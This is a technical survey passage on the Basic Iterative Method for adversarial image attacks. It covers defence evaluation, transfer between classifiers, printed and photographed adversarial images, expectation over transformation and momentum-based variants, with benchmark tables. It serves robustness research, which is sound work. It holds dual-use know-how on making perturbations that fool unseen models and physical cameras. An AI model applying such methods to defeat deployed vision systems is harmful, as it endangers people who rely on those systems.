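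Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. A comparison reveals a problem only if the other attack finds adversarial examples that BIM missed, and some defences hinder several kinds of attack. Carlini and colleagues point out, for example, that randomness disrupts gradients and also causes many gradient-free attacks to fail. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise the growing use of five common warning signs as a conclusive test. They argue that the signs miss some cases of gradient obfuscation, which is a particular concern for defences that add random noise to the network. Carlini and colleagues describe their own, longer checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient.

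### BIM as a first test

BIM is still useful for testing defences, because any adversarial example it finds within the budget proves that the model can be fooled on that image. If 20 steps of BIM bring accuracy close to zero, the evaluator has shown with very little computation that the defence fails. By comparison, when every attack in AutoAttack fails on an image, the two versions of APGD alone take 1,000 steps, and Square Attack makes up to 5,000 more queries to the model.

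Carlini and colleagues consider tests not adapted to the defence to be of very limited use, because withstanding them is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. This is a good reason not to accept a defence just because it survives BIM, but evaluators can still reject a defence that fails against it.

A simple attack is also easier to fix when it fails. Tramèr and colleagues kept their attacks as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent so that they could more easily see why an attempt had failed. One defense they attacked took a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Its inventors had reported 13.5% accuracy after 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues kept PGD but ran it for 100 steps on the average of the three networks' probabilities, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of only 0.031.

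Researchers have still not settled on one attack that is always strongest. In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked models by AutoAttack, although another attack had done better against the second-ranked model. Doldo and colleagues relied on BIM under another name in 2025. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes BIM as a baseline for newer transfer attacks.

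## Why BIM images often fail on other models and through a camera

An attacker who has a model's weights can usually fool that model with BIM, but the same images fool other models much less reliably and often stop working once someone prints and photographs them. In both cases, BIM used the gradients of one system to make the image, which was then tested on a different system, either a network with other weights or the same network behind a printer and a camera. FGSM images lose less of their effect under both changes, although some ways of counting exaggerate the difference.

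### Transfer between four Inception models

In their second 2016 paper, Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial images on one ImageNet classifier and tried them on three others. Models A and B were Inception v3 networks with different random starting weights. Model C was an Inception v3 with a different activation function (the nonlinear function applied after most layers), and model D was an Inception v4. Each test used 1,000 random images and a budget of 16.

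The table shows two scores for images made on model A, the source, and tried on model B, the target. The transfer rate is the share of images that fooled the target, counting only those that the source model classified correctly when clean and incorrectly after the attack. It suits an attacker who tests each image on the source model first and discards the failures. The error rate covers all 1,000 images and suits an attacker who uses every image.

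| | FGSM | BIM | BIM towards the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 error on A, all images | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Top-1 error on B, all images | 52% | 51% | 32% |
| Top-1 transfer rate from A to B | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Top-5 error on A, all images | 46% | 76% | 94% |
| Top-5 error on B, all images | 28% | 17% | 12% |
| Top-5 transfer rate from A to B | 50% | 15% | 8% |

FGSM leads BIM by ten points on the top-1 transfer rate but by only one point on the error rate, and one point is well within sampling error for 1,000 images. Most of the ten-point gap comes from the transfer rate's denominator, the number of images that newly fooled model A. A standard Inception v3 misclassifies about 220 of 1,000 clean images. If those images stay misclassified under attack, FGSM newly fooled model A on about 430 images and BIM on about 560. That would mean about 240 of the FGSM images (56%)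 and 260 of the BIM images (46%) also fooled model B, so BIM produced at least as many working images as FGSM. Its transfer rate is lower because it fooled model A on about 130 more images, which were presumably harder to attack and so less likely to fool model B.

The other pairs of models show a similar pattern, though the remaining gap is somewhat larger. Across all twelve pairs, FGSM leads by an average of about 15 points in transfer rate but only about 5 points in top-1 error rate. Its error rate is higher in every pair, by 1 to 10 points.

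The denominator cannot explain the gap between FGSM and BIM in the top-5 figures. Across all images, FGSM pushed the true class out of model B's top five on 28% of images and BIM on 17%. About 6% of clean images already fail this test, so FGSM caused roughly twice as many new errors as BIM. On model A the order is reversed, with 46% for FGSM and 76% for BIM. BIM can therefore push the true class out of the top five on the model it attacks and still leave it in the top five on a near-identical network.

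The least-likely-class variant fooled model A on almost every image but transferred worst. Its images caused a 32% top-1 error on model B, only about ten points above the error on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step attacks are best when the attacker cannot inspect the target, and that the poor transfer of iterative attacks gives models some indirect protection. Both conclusions were reasonable in 2016 for attacks made on a single surrogate, but later variants of BIM, including one with momentum, transfer much better than FGSM.

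### What happens as the number of steps grows

Dong and colleagues avoided the problem of denominators by using 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly, and by counting success over all of them. Images made on Inception v3 gave these success rates at a budget of 16:

| Target | FGSM | BIM, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% |
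| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% |

They repeated the test with each of the other three networks as the surrogate. Averaged over the twelve pairs of different models, FGSM succeeded on 28.6% of images and BIM on 24.2%. This gap of about four points is close to the error-rate gap in the 2016 test. BIM did better than FGSM in two pairs, both with Inception v3 as the target.

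Dong and colleagues ran BIM on Inception v3 with one to ten steps and found that success on the three other networks gradually fell as the number of steps rose. They plotted this result without giving numbers. If they kept their usual rule of α = ε/T, the one-step attack has a step size of 16 and is the same as FGSM, so the table gives the results for one and ten steps. On that assumption, going from one step to ten raised white-box success by about 28 points and lowered success on the other networks by 5 to 9 points.

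Tao and colleagues found the same decline on similar networks. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) also found it in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* when they attacked Inception v3. Inception v4's accuracy on the resulting images rose as BIM took more steps.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of the number of steps, because under α = ε/T adding steps also makes each one smaller. In a test by Dong and colleagues that fixed the step size at 1 and used more steps for larger budgets, BIM's success on ResNet-152 rose roughly in proportion to the budget. Transfer can therefore improve with more steps if the image is also allowed to change more.

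### Overfitting to the surrogate

The usual explanation is that BIM overfits. In ordinary training, a model overfits when it learns details of its training data that do not hold for new data. Dong and colleagues apply this idea to attacks, with the adversarial image as the thing being trained, the surrogate as the training data, and the target as the new data. A long search finds changes that exploit the surrogate's particular weights, and those changes have little effect on a network with different weights. Kurakin and colleagues suggested this explanation in 2016 but wrote that they had not studied it further.

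If the analogy holds, more training data should help, and a second experiment by Dong and colleagues supports this. They attacked three networks at once by averaging their logits, computing the cross-entropy loss from the average, and following its gradient. They then tested the images on a fourth network that was not used in the attack. The last two columns of the table give the best result from any single surrogate against the same target.

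| Held-out target | FGSM, three surrogates | BIM, three surrogates | FGSM, best single surrogate | BIM, best single surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 35.0% | 37.8% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 28.2% | 22.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 27.5% | 24.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 27.2% | 22.8% |

With three surrogates, BIM transferred better than FGSM to every target. FGSM gained between 9 and 12 points over its best single surrogate, while BIM gained between 21 and 38. BIM also beat FGSM when the networks' probabilities or losses were averaged instead of their logits. BIM's gain from the extra surrogates is the strongest evidence for overfitting, since its update rule and number of steps stayed the same and only the models behind the gradient changed. It also shows that taking several steps does not in itself hurt transfer. When a change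 has to work on three networks, a more thorough search finds changes that are more likely to work on a fourth.

Kurakin and colleagues ran the least-likely-class variant for the same number of steps as plain BIM, so the number of steps cannot explain why the variant does so badly. The two methods differ only in their objective, and the changes that raise the probability of a very unlikely class on one network may do very little on another.

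Overfitting describes the pattern but doesn't identify which part of the change is specific to the surrogate. To investigate this, Naseer and colleagues examined the intermediate features that a network computes between its input and output, and measured how far an attack moves them from their values on the clean image. As BIM took more steps, this distance shrank and the images transferred less well to other models. A long attack may therefore change the network's final decision while leaving its intermediate features mostly intact. However, this correlation alone doesn't establish that one trend caused the other.

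### Local maxima and unsteady steps

Dong and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, arguing that different models learn similar class boundaries but that each also has small exceptional regions where it makes errors that other models don't. BIM always moves uphill on the surrogate's loss, so it can get stuck at a local maximum in one of these regions and produce an image that fools only the surrogate.

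None of the experiments checks whether BIM's images end up in such regions. Dong and colleagues call these maxima "poor", but a maximum can be poor for transfer and still give a very high loss on the surrogate, where BIM succeeded on every image. Tao and colleagues found that their own attack raised the surrogate's loss faster than BIM with momentum did, yet transferred less well to adversarially trained models. They concluded that solving the surrogate's optimization problem more accurately does not ensure better transfer.

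Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 images on Inception v3 and computed the cosine similarity between successive perturbations. It was lower for BIM than for BIM with momentum, so plain BIM changes direction more from one step to the next. They infer that steadier steps carry the image past the exceptional regions. But their data show only that the attack with the steadier path also transferred better, and momentum might help for some other reason.

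Changing BIM's step rule, without accumulating a direction from past steps, can improve transfer about as much as momentum does. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Tao and colleagues' adaptive step rule, in the version that averages all the squared gradients so far, raised success from 21.2% to 45.7% on Inception v4, from 19.3% to 42.9% on Inception-ResNet v2, and from 16.9% to 34.2% on ResNet-101.

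We can't tell from this result which change made the difference, because Tao and colleagues made several at once. They stopped taking the sign of the gradient, let the steps shrink over time, chose the step size from seven candidates, and clipped the image instead of limiting each step to ε/T. Their first step was also far larger than BIM's. Under the published formula, it moves each pixel by about 0.0625, which is the whole budget of 16 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and half of it if they run from −1 to 1. On a scale of 0 to 255, it would be too small to have any effect. Each BIM step covered a tenth of the budget. The attack therefore began much as FGSM does and made corrections in later steps.

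### The size of the change

A simpler explanation is that BIM usually changes the image less than FGSM does, because later steps can undo earlier changes to a pixel. When they introduced BIM, Kurakin and colleagues noted that its images do not always lie at the edge of the box.

With ten steps of 1.6, a pixel that goes backwards twice ends 9.6 levels from its original value instead of 16. If half the pixels do this and the rest go straight to the edge, the root-mean-square change falls from 16 to about 13.2. Steadier steps cancel out less, so they produce a larger total change, which Dong and colleagues mention as another possible reason why momentum helps. Under the rule α = ε/T, the steadiness of the steps almost determines the size of the change, since the distance a pixel travels depends only on how many of its steps cancel out. Their cosine similarities therefore cannot show whether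 momentum helps because the steps are steadier or because the total change is larger.

There is good evidence that larger perturbations transfer better. When Kurakin and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from 8 to 16 for attacks between two Inception v3 networks, the number of images that fooled the source network grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. The gain on the source was small because the attack already fooled it at the lower budget.

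The smaller total change in BIM images is unlikely to fully explain why they fool other models less often than FGSM images do. The 2016 version of BIM ran four more steps than a pixel needed to reach the maximum change, which gave pixels that reversed direction a chance to reach it. Even so, its error rates on other models were about five percentage points below FGSM's on average. None of these studies compares FGSM and BIM images with the same total change, which would test the explanation directly.

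### Interactions between parts of the change

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, propose a mathematical account based on game theory. They divide the perturbation into regions and ask how much the regions depend on one another. Let v(S) be the rise in the loss when the attacker changes only the regions in the set S. The interaction between regions a and b is

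I(a, b) = average over S of { [v(S with a and b) − v(S with a)] − [v(S with b) − v(S)] }

where S ranges over sets of the other regions. Suppose there are only two regions. If changing a alone raises the loss by 2, changing b alone raises it by 3, and changing both raises it by 9, the interaction is (9 − 2) − (3 − 0) = 4. The two changes achieve 4 more together than they would separately.

The account has two parts. Zhang and colleagues first argue that attacks with many steps produce larger interactions than attacks with one step. They approximate the loss by a quadratic function, for which the total interaction is δᵀHδ. Here δ is the change to the image and H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each pixel's slope changes as each other pixel changes. They then split the gradient into components along the eigenvectors of H, which are directions in which the loss curves at a constant rate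 λ. If β is the total strength of the attack, a single step multiplies every component by β. A long series of tiny steps multiplies it by

(e^(βλ) − 1) / λ

With β = 1, a direction with no curvature gets a factor of 1 from both attacks, while a direction with λ = 2 gets about 3.2 from the many small steps and 1 from the single step. The multi-step attack therefore concentrates on the directions in which the loss curves upwards most sharply, where the pixel changes reinforce one another.

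The second part connects interactions with transfer. Two models may both classify an image as a cat but rank different classes second. If the surrogate ranks dog second, an attack on it tends to strengthen the evidence for a dog, which does little against a target that ranks horse second. Zhang and colleagues argue that large interactions go with this focus on one rival class, whereas an attack that mainly weakens the evidence for the cat should work on both models.

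The proof that more steps mean larger interactions covers a simpler attack than BIM. It assumes a quadratic loss and infinitely many tiny steps, and it leaves out the sign and the clipping. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sign multiplied by a tiny step roughly approximates the gradient in a complex network. This is doubtful because the sign rule ignores the size of each slope. Their argument that larger interactions lead to poor transfer also depends on an assumption about how models differ, which they base on experience with such networks and do not derive.

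Their experiment is more persuasive. They attacked two ResNets and two DenseNets on 50 ImageNet images, varied the attack's settings, and stopped every attack when the perturbation reached the same L2 length. They then tested the ResNet images on the DenseNets and vice versa. Perturbations with larger interactions on the surrogate transferred less well, and the correlation was strong. Differences in L2 size cannot explain this pattern because every perturbation had the same L2 length. However, the attacks penalized the size of the change instead of clipping it as BIM does, so the result is only indirect evidence about BIM.

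Zhang and colleagues also report that adding a penalty for interactions to the attack's loss significantly improved transfer. This intervention is better evidence that interactions hurt transfer than a correlation is, although the penalty may also alter other properties of the perturbation. The interaction account is compatible with overfitting, since interactions could be one way a perturbation comes to depend on the surrogate's details.

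### Printing and photographing BIM images

A camera test changes the input instead of the model. In the paper that introduced BIM, Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial images for an Inception v3 network, printed them, photographed the prints, and gave the photographs to the same network. The attacker therefore knew the weights but had no control over how the printer and camera changed each pixel.

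The experiment in "Adversarial examples in the physical world" used an ordinary office printer at 600 dots per inch and a Nexus 5X phone. Each sheet held pairs of clean and adversarial images with QR codes in the corners, which a program used to straighten the photograph and cut out each image at its original size. Photographs were discarded if the program could not find all four codes, which usually removed 3% to 6% of the images and never more than 10%. The phone was held roughly straight in front of the page in normal indoor light, and the angle, distance and lighting were deliberately not controlled any further.

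Each combination of attack and budget had two sets of 102 images. One set was chosen at random. The other contained only images that the network classified correctly when clean but misclassified after the attack, with at least 80% confidence and the true class outside its top five predictions. This selection imitates an attacker who checks each image on a computer and prints only the most promising ones.

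Their measure, the destruction rate, is

d = (images right when clean, wrong after the attack, and right again in the photograph) / (images right when clean and wrong after the attack)

A low rate means that the attack survives. The table gives the rates for top-1 classification.

| Budget | FGSM, random | FGSM, selected | BIM, random | BIM, selected | Least likely class, random | Least likely class, selected |
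|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

FGSM images survived photography best at every budget and those from the least-likely-class variant survived worst, the same order as in the transfer tests. On the random images at a budget of 16, photography also made FGSM a stronger attack than BIM. The network's accuracy on BIM images rose from 28.4% to 49.0% after they were photographed, while its accuracy on FGSM images barely changed, from 36.3% to 36.4%.

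The samples are small. At a budget of 16, only about half of the random images were classified correctly before the FGSM or BIM attack and incorrectly after it, so each of those rates has a margin of error of roughly ten to fifteen points. The 28-point gap between FGSM and BIM is too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller differences in the table may be.

Kurakin and colleagues attribute this order to BIM's subtler pixel changes, which printing and photography are more likely to wipe out than FGSM's. They did not expect selection to make BIM's images more fragile, but it raised the destruction rate at a budget of 16 from 40.4% to 60.0%. They suggest that BIM often reaches high confidence through pixel changes that depend closely on one another, and that a camera disrupts this dependence.

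The way the images were selected may explain part of this result. At a budget of 16, the network correctly classified 93.3% of the clean photographs in BIM's selected set but only 72.9% in its random set. The selected pictures were easier to recognise through a camera, so more of them would be classified correctly again once the attack weakened. For FGSM, the figures were similar, at 81.8% and 79.8%. FGSM seldom produces a confident error, and when it does, the picture may be one that the network easily misclassifies. As in the transfer test, selecting images on which an attack succeeded against the source model gives each attack a different set of pictures.

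### Brightness, blur, noise and compression

To find out which part of the process damages the attacks, Kurakin and colleagues applied simpler transformations by computer to the same 1,000 images, at a budget of 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and BIM images and less than 20% of the least-likely-class images. Gaussian blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative attacks, but no transformation destroyed every adversarial image.

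These results fit the explanation based on fine detail. A change in brightness adds about the same amount to every pixel, so the differences between neighbouring pixels stay about the same. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so nearby changes of opposite sign cancel. JPEG compression saves space partly by storing fine detail less accurately. Blur and compression therefore weaken an attack that relies on pixel-scale patterns far more than a change in brightness does.

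Kurakin and colleagues showed several printed adversarial images to a phone camera app that ran a different classifier from the one used to make them. The app labelled the clean prints correctly and the adversarial prints incorrectly. The paper presents this as a demonstration and gives no success rate.

### Optimizing over expected transformations

The 2016 attacks did not account for the camera, so Kurakin and colleagues described their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by modelling the camera while making the image. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) did this with a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). An EOT attack looks for one image that works on average over many random transformations, such as rotations, changes of scale and noise.

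If t is a random transformation and y* is the wrong class the attacker wants, the attack maximizes

average over t of { log p(y*|t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) }

The first term rewards changes that still produce the wrong class after the transformation. The second penalizes visible differences, which Athalye and colleagues measure in a colour space where distances roughly match what people perceive. The number λ sets the balance between them. At each step, the program draws a fresh batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and moves the image along the average gradient. A change that works only for one exact arrangement of pixels contributes little to this average because most transformations spoil it. Attackers use the same technique against randomized defences, averaging over random versions of the defended model.

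For solid objects, the attacker changes the texture (the pattern of colours on the surface), and the transformation includes drawing the object from a random viewpoint. For a fixed viewpoint and lighting, each pixel of the drawing is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues added random colour errors to the transformations for objects they planned to print, because their 3D printer reproduced colours inaccurately. All the tests used an Inception v3 model and randomly chosen target classes.

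| Test | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, 1,000 transformations each | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 textures on simulated objects, 100 views each | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle", 100 photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso", 100 photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network recognised the unmodified turtle and baseball in every photograph. The flat images had to withstand rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, noise, and changes in scale, position and brightness. In the 2016 test, by contrast, the camera faced the page almost directly, and a program straightened the photographs before classification.

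The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Athalye and colleagues printed only two objects and replaced the fixed pixel budget with a penalty, which left some of their changes easy to see. Even so, their attack targeted a specific wrong class, as the least-likely-class variant does, and that variant's images fared worst in the 2016 photographs. The difference in outcome shows that iterative attacks are not inherently fragile. BIM's images often failed when photographed because its loss was computed only on the exact digital image. An attacker can address this by averaging the gradient over simulated photographs while keeping BIM's small steps and clipping.

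This robustness extends only to transformations like the ones the attacker planned for, and Athalye and colleagues give no guarantee for others. They found that resisting a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image. For example, resisting rotation, shifting and rescaling together takes a larger change than resisting rotation alone. If the range is too wide, no adversarial image exists. For instance, none can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

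## BIM as the control in studies of transfer attacks

Many transfer attacks are BIM with one part changed. BIM then serves as the control, and the difference in success rate shows how much the change helped. It doesn't show that the new attack is strong, because BIM transfers badly. The comparison is even weaker if the new attack also used more computation or included improvements from earlier papers.

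### How momentum extends BIM

The best-known of these attacks is MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues made by adding momentum to BIM. Momentum is a standard technique for training networks. The attack keeps a running total of past gradients, g, and follows the sign of the total instead of the sign of the latest gradient:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The running total starts at zero. A gradient from k steps ago has a weight of μᵏ, where μ is the decay factor. The attack divides each new gradient by the sum of its absolute values, because Dong and colleagues noticed that gradients vary in scale from step to step. BIM doesn't need this division because it uses only the signs of each gradient, but in a running total one very large gradient could outweigh the others.

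Varying μ gives a family of attacks with BIM at one end and FGSM at the other. If μ is 0, the first term disappears and only the latest gradient remains. Dividing it by a positive number doesn't change any signs, so the attack takes the same steps as BIM. If μ is very large, the first gradient outweighs all the later ones. Every step then goes in the same direction, and with α = ε/T the attack ends at the FGSM image.

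Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with values of μ from 0 to 2. The attack's success rate on three other networks peaked at about μ = 1, where all past gradients count equally. At μ = 2, the first of ten gradients has 512 times the weight of the last, so the attack is close to FGSM.

The two-pixel example shows how momentum changes an attack's path. The loss rises by 6d₁ − d₁² + 2d₂, and the budget is 8. BIM and MI-FGSM each take four steps of 2, and MI-FGSM uses μ = 1.

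| Step | MI-FGSM's slopes before the step | Running total | MI-FGSM position | Gain | BIM position | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 2 | 0.75, 0.25 | (2, 2) | 12 | (2, 2) | 12 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 1.25, 0.75 | (4, 4) | 16 | (4, 4) | 16 |
| 3 | −2, 2 | 0.75, 1.25 | (6, 6) | 12 | (2, 6) | 20 |
| 4 | −6, 2 | 0, 1.50 | (6, 8) | 16 | (4, 8) | 24 |

The paths separate at step 3. The first pixel's slope has turned negative, so BIM reverses, but MI-FGSM's running total is still positive and moves the pixel to 6. At step 4 the total for that pixel is zero, so the pixel stays at 6. MI-FGSM ends with a larger change to the image and a smaller gain in the loss than BIM. Momentum's benefit for transfer therefore doesn't always come from a better search of the surrogate's loss.

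On real networks, momentum barely reduced white-box success. MI-FGSM's success rate was within 0.1 points of BIM's on each of the four surrogates that Dong and colleagues attacked, and far higher than BIM's on other networks. The table gives success rates at a budget of 16, with ten steps for the iterative attacks. The last two columns are averages over all four surrogates.

| Attack | Inception v3 to Inception v4 | Other standard networks | Adversarially trained networks |
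|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.2% | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| BIM | 22.8% | 24.2% | 7.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 48.8% | 52.4% | 17.0% |

Adding momentum more than doubled BIM's average success rate on both kinds of target. With 1,000 images per test, sampling error on a single rate is at most about three points, so chance can't explain the 26-point gap on Inception v4. MI-FGSM also beat FGSM, which matters because BIM alone would have been a weak baseline. Both FGSM and BIM are special cases of MI-FGSM.

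### What later attacks change

Later attacks alter different parts of BIM's step.

| Part of the step | Example of a change | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the surrogate | Resize and pad the image at random | Use the image as it is |
| Gradient | Average the gradients of nearby images | Use one gradient, at the current image |
| Loss | Disrupt the network's intermediate features | Use cross-entropy |
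| Surrogate | Combine several networks | Use one network |
| Direction of the update | Accumulate past gradients | Set μ to 0 |

Input transformations are meant to produce changes that don't depend on the exact position or size of the picture. The diverse inputs method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. The translation-invariant method (TIM) is designed to find a change that works on shifted copies of the image. It smooths the gradient, which takes less time than computing one for each copy. Admix blends in a small amount of a picture from another class. In all three, the attacker uses the altered images only to compute the gradient, then applies the step to the unaltered adversarial image.

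Gradient averaging is similar but uses images close to the current one. Variance tuning takes the average gradient in a small neighbourhood, subtracts the current gradient, and uses the difference to correct the current gradient. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the current gradient cancels out, leaving only the neighbourhood average. The gradient relevance attack (GRA) also averages over neighbours, and it penalises pixels whose gradient signs keep changing between steps.

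Feature losses replace cross-entropy with a loss computed from the network's intermediate features. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) averages gradients over randomly masked copies of the image to estimate which features support the correct answer, then perturbs the image to suppress them. The neuron attribution-based attack (NAA) has the same aim but estimates each neuron's contribution to the output differently. Both attacks assume that networks are more alike in their intermediate features than in their final decision rules.

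Other attacks keep the loss but change how its gradient passes back through the surrogate. The skip gradient method (SGM), for instance, takes more of the gradient from a residual network's skip connections, which carry signals around blocks of layers. Ensemble attacks combine the outputs of several surrogates, as in the three-network experiment by Dong and colleagues.

BIM is a competing method rather than a control for generation-based attacks. These attacks train a separate network to produce the perturbation in a single pass, so they have no component that could be removed to leave BIM.

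### How BIM became the usual comparison

The shared structure is the main reason for comparing with BIM, but a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, may also have encouraged the comparison. The organisers supplied 5,000 images, set budgets between 4 and 16, and ran every attack's images through every submitted defence. Dong and colleagues won both the targeted and untargeted attack contests. Their untargeted entry ran ten steps of MI-FGSM on the combined logits of eight networks.

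The contest therefore promoted BIM's successor, MI-FGSM, more directly than BIM itself. Still, MI-FGSM reduces to BIM when μ = 0, so anyone who builds on MI-FGSM also gets BIM. The winning entry's ten steps became the convention for untargeted attacks.

Software availability probably also encouraged researchers to use BIM. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, note that general libraries such as CleverHans, Foolbox and Torchattacks include very few transfer attacks, most of them outdated. A researcher could run BIM from a library but often had to find or rewrite the code for a newer attack. This explanation is a plausible guess, since availability doesn't show why any particular study used BIM.

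Jin and colleagues deliberately chose BIM as the baseline of TAA-Bench, their library of ten attacks. They reasoned that BIM gives other methods a common reference point because nobody had optimised it for transfer. They also treat better transfer than BIM's as a sign of an effective attack. Their reason for choosing BIM is sound, but how much an attack proves by outperforming it depends on how hard BIM is to beat.

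### Designing the comparison

A sound ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, keeps the surrogate, the targets, their preprocessing, the images, ε, α and T the same. Li and colleagues tested BIM images from a ResNet-50 on nine other networks and found that average accuracy rose from 86.16% to 87.79% when each network first resized and cropped the images as it normally would. A paper that skips this preprocessing for the new attack but not for the control gives the new attack a small advantage.

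The control should be the full attack without the component being tested, and this control is often not BIM. Wang and colleagues built most of the input transformations in their 2026 benchmark on top of MI-FGSM. They generated the images on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 and ten steps, then tested them on seven other networks and five defences. The averages below cover those twelve targets.

| Attack | Average success | Lead over BIM | Lead over MI-FGSM |
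|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 21.7% | | |
| MI-FGSM | 33.1% | 11.5 points | |
| MI-FGSM with TIM | 33.9% | 12.2 points | 0.7 points |
| MI-FGSM with DIM | 45.6% | 23.9 points | 12.4 points |
| MI-FGSM with Admix | 53.0% | 31.4 points | 19.9 points |

The attack with TIM beats BIM by 12 points, but nearly all of that lead comes from momentum. Momentum also accounts for about half of the DIM attack's lead over BIM. A paper that compared either attack only with BIM would wrongly attribute the gains from momentum, an older method, to the transformation.

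TIM's effect also varies by target, which the average doesn't show. TIM raised success from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean images, but lowered it from 28.1% to 19.0% on Swin, a vision transformer. An ablation with only one kind of target could have shown either a large benefit or a clear loss.

When an attack combines several changes, testing every combination shows whether the changes' effects overlap. Dong and colleagues report results that allow this comparison for momentum and ensembles, with each of four standard networks as the target in turn.

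| | One surrogate | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 24.2% | 57.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 52.4% | 78.8% |

Momentum added 28 points with one surrogate and 21 with three. If the gains from momentum and from extra surrogates were independent, the combined attack would have reached about 86%. The gains therefore partly overlap, which an experiment with a single surrogate could not have shown.

Even with the same settings and perturbation budget, MI-FGSM tends to change the image more than BIM does, so an ablation can show that momentum helps without showing why.

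### A low bar

BIM had the lowest average of the 27 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. FGSM, an older, one-step attack, had a higher average and did better on all twelve targets other than the surrogate. Beating BIM under these conditions is therefore weak evidence of progress.

The published averages overstate how well BIM transfers because they include its 99.6% white-box success on the ResNet-50 used to make the images. Leaving it out changes the comparison.

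| Attack | Published average | Average without the surrogate | Multiple of BIM, without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 28.7% | 1.3 |
| BIM | 27.7% | 21.7% | 1.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% | 1.5 |
| Variance tuning with momentum | 52.7% | 48.8% | 2.3 |
| GRA | 67.9% | 65.4% | 3.0 |

FGSM's lead over BIM grows from under three points to seven. GRA's score is three times BIM's, twice MI-FGSM's and about a third higher than variance tuning's. A paper that reported only the comparison with BIM would make GRA seem a much bigger advance over earlier work than it was.

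Two attacks in the benchmark beat BIM but did worse on average than FGSM, which computes only one gradient. I-FGS²M, which takes larger steps on pixels with larger gradients, averaged 25.7% on the twelve targets. VA-I-FGSM, which lets the image exceed the perturbation budget during the search, averaged 26.7%. Both might still be useful as parts of another attack.

Wang and colleagues also point out that several newer attacks fail to beat variance tuning. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it in their tables, ten had a lower average. All ten beat BIM, so comparing them only with BIM could not have shown that they were weaker than variance tuning.

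The same happens with ensembles. The benchmark includes SVRE, an attack designed to reduce disagreement between the gradients of several surrogates. On the nine targets outside the ensemble, SVRE with four surrogates averaged 51.4%, while BIM with a single ResNet-50 averaged 19.1%. Momentum and the extra networks together account for this whole difference, because a plain ensemble that combines the four networks' outputs and also uses momentum averaged 52.2%. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to BIM, averaged 27.7% with only the ResNet-50.

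### Errors the attack did not cause

The benchmark's success rates include the target's errors on clean images, and these errors matter most for the adversarially trained target. On that target, BIM had a success rate of 39.7%, FGSM 40.0% and MI-FGSM 40.6%. On VGG-16, an ordinary network, the three attacks' success rates ranged from 36.5% to 57.9%.

Error rates that barely change from one attack to another suggest that the attacks aren't causing most of the errors. Adversarially trained ImageNet models often misclassify many clean images. Wong and colleagues trained two ResNet-50s that misclassified 39.1% and 44.5% of clean images, so a clean error rate close to 40% would not be unusual.

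The benchmark's other results help narrow down the clean error rate. The weakest generation-based attack had a success rate of 38.4% on the adversarially trained model, so the clean error rate can't be much higher unless that attack corrected some of the model's mistakes. If it is 38%, BIM newly fools about 3% of the images that the model gets right, MI-FGSM about 4%, and GRA, with a published rate of 49.7%, about 19%. Measured this way, GRA does about seven times as well as BIM on this target, compared with 1.25 times using the published rates.

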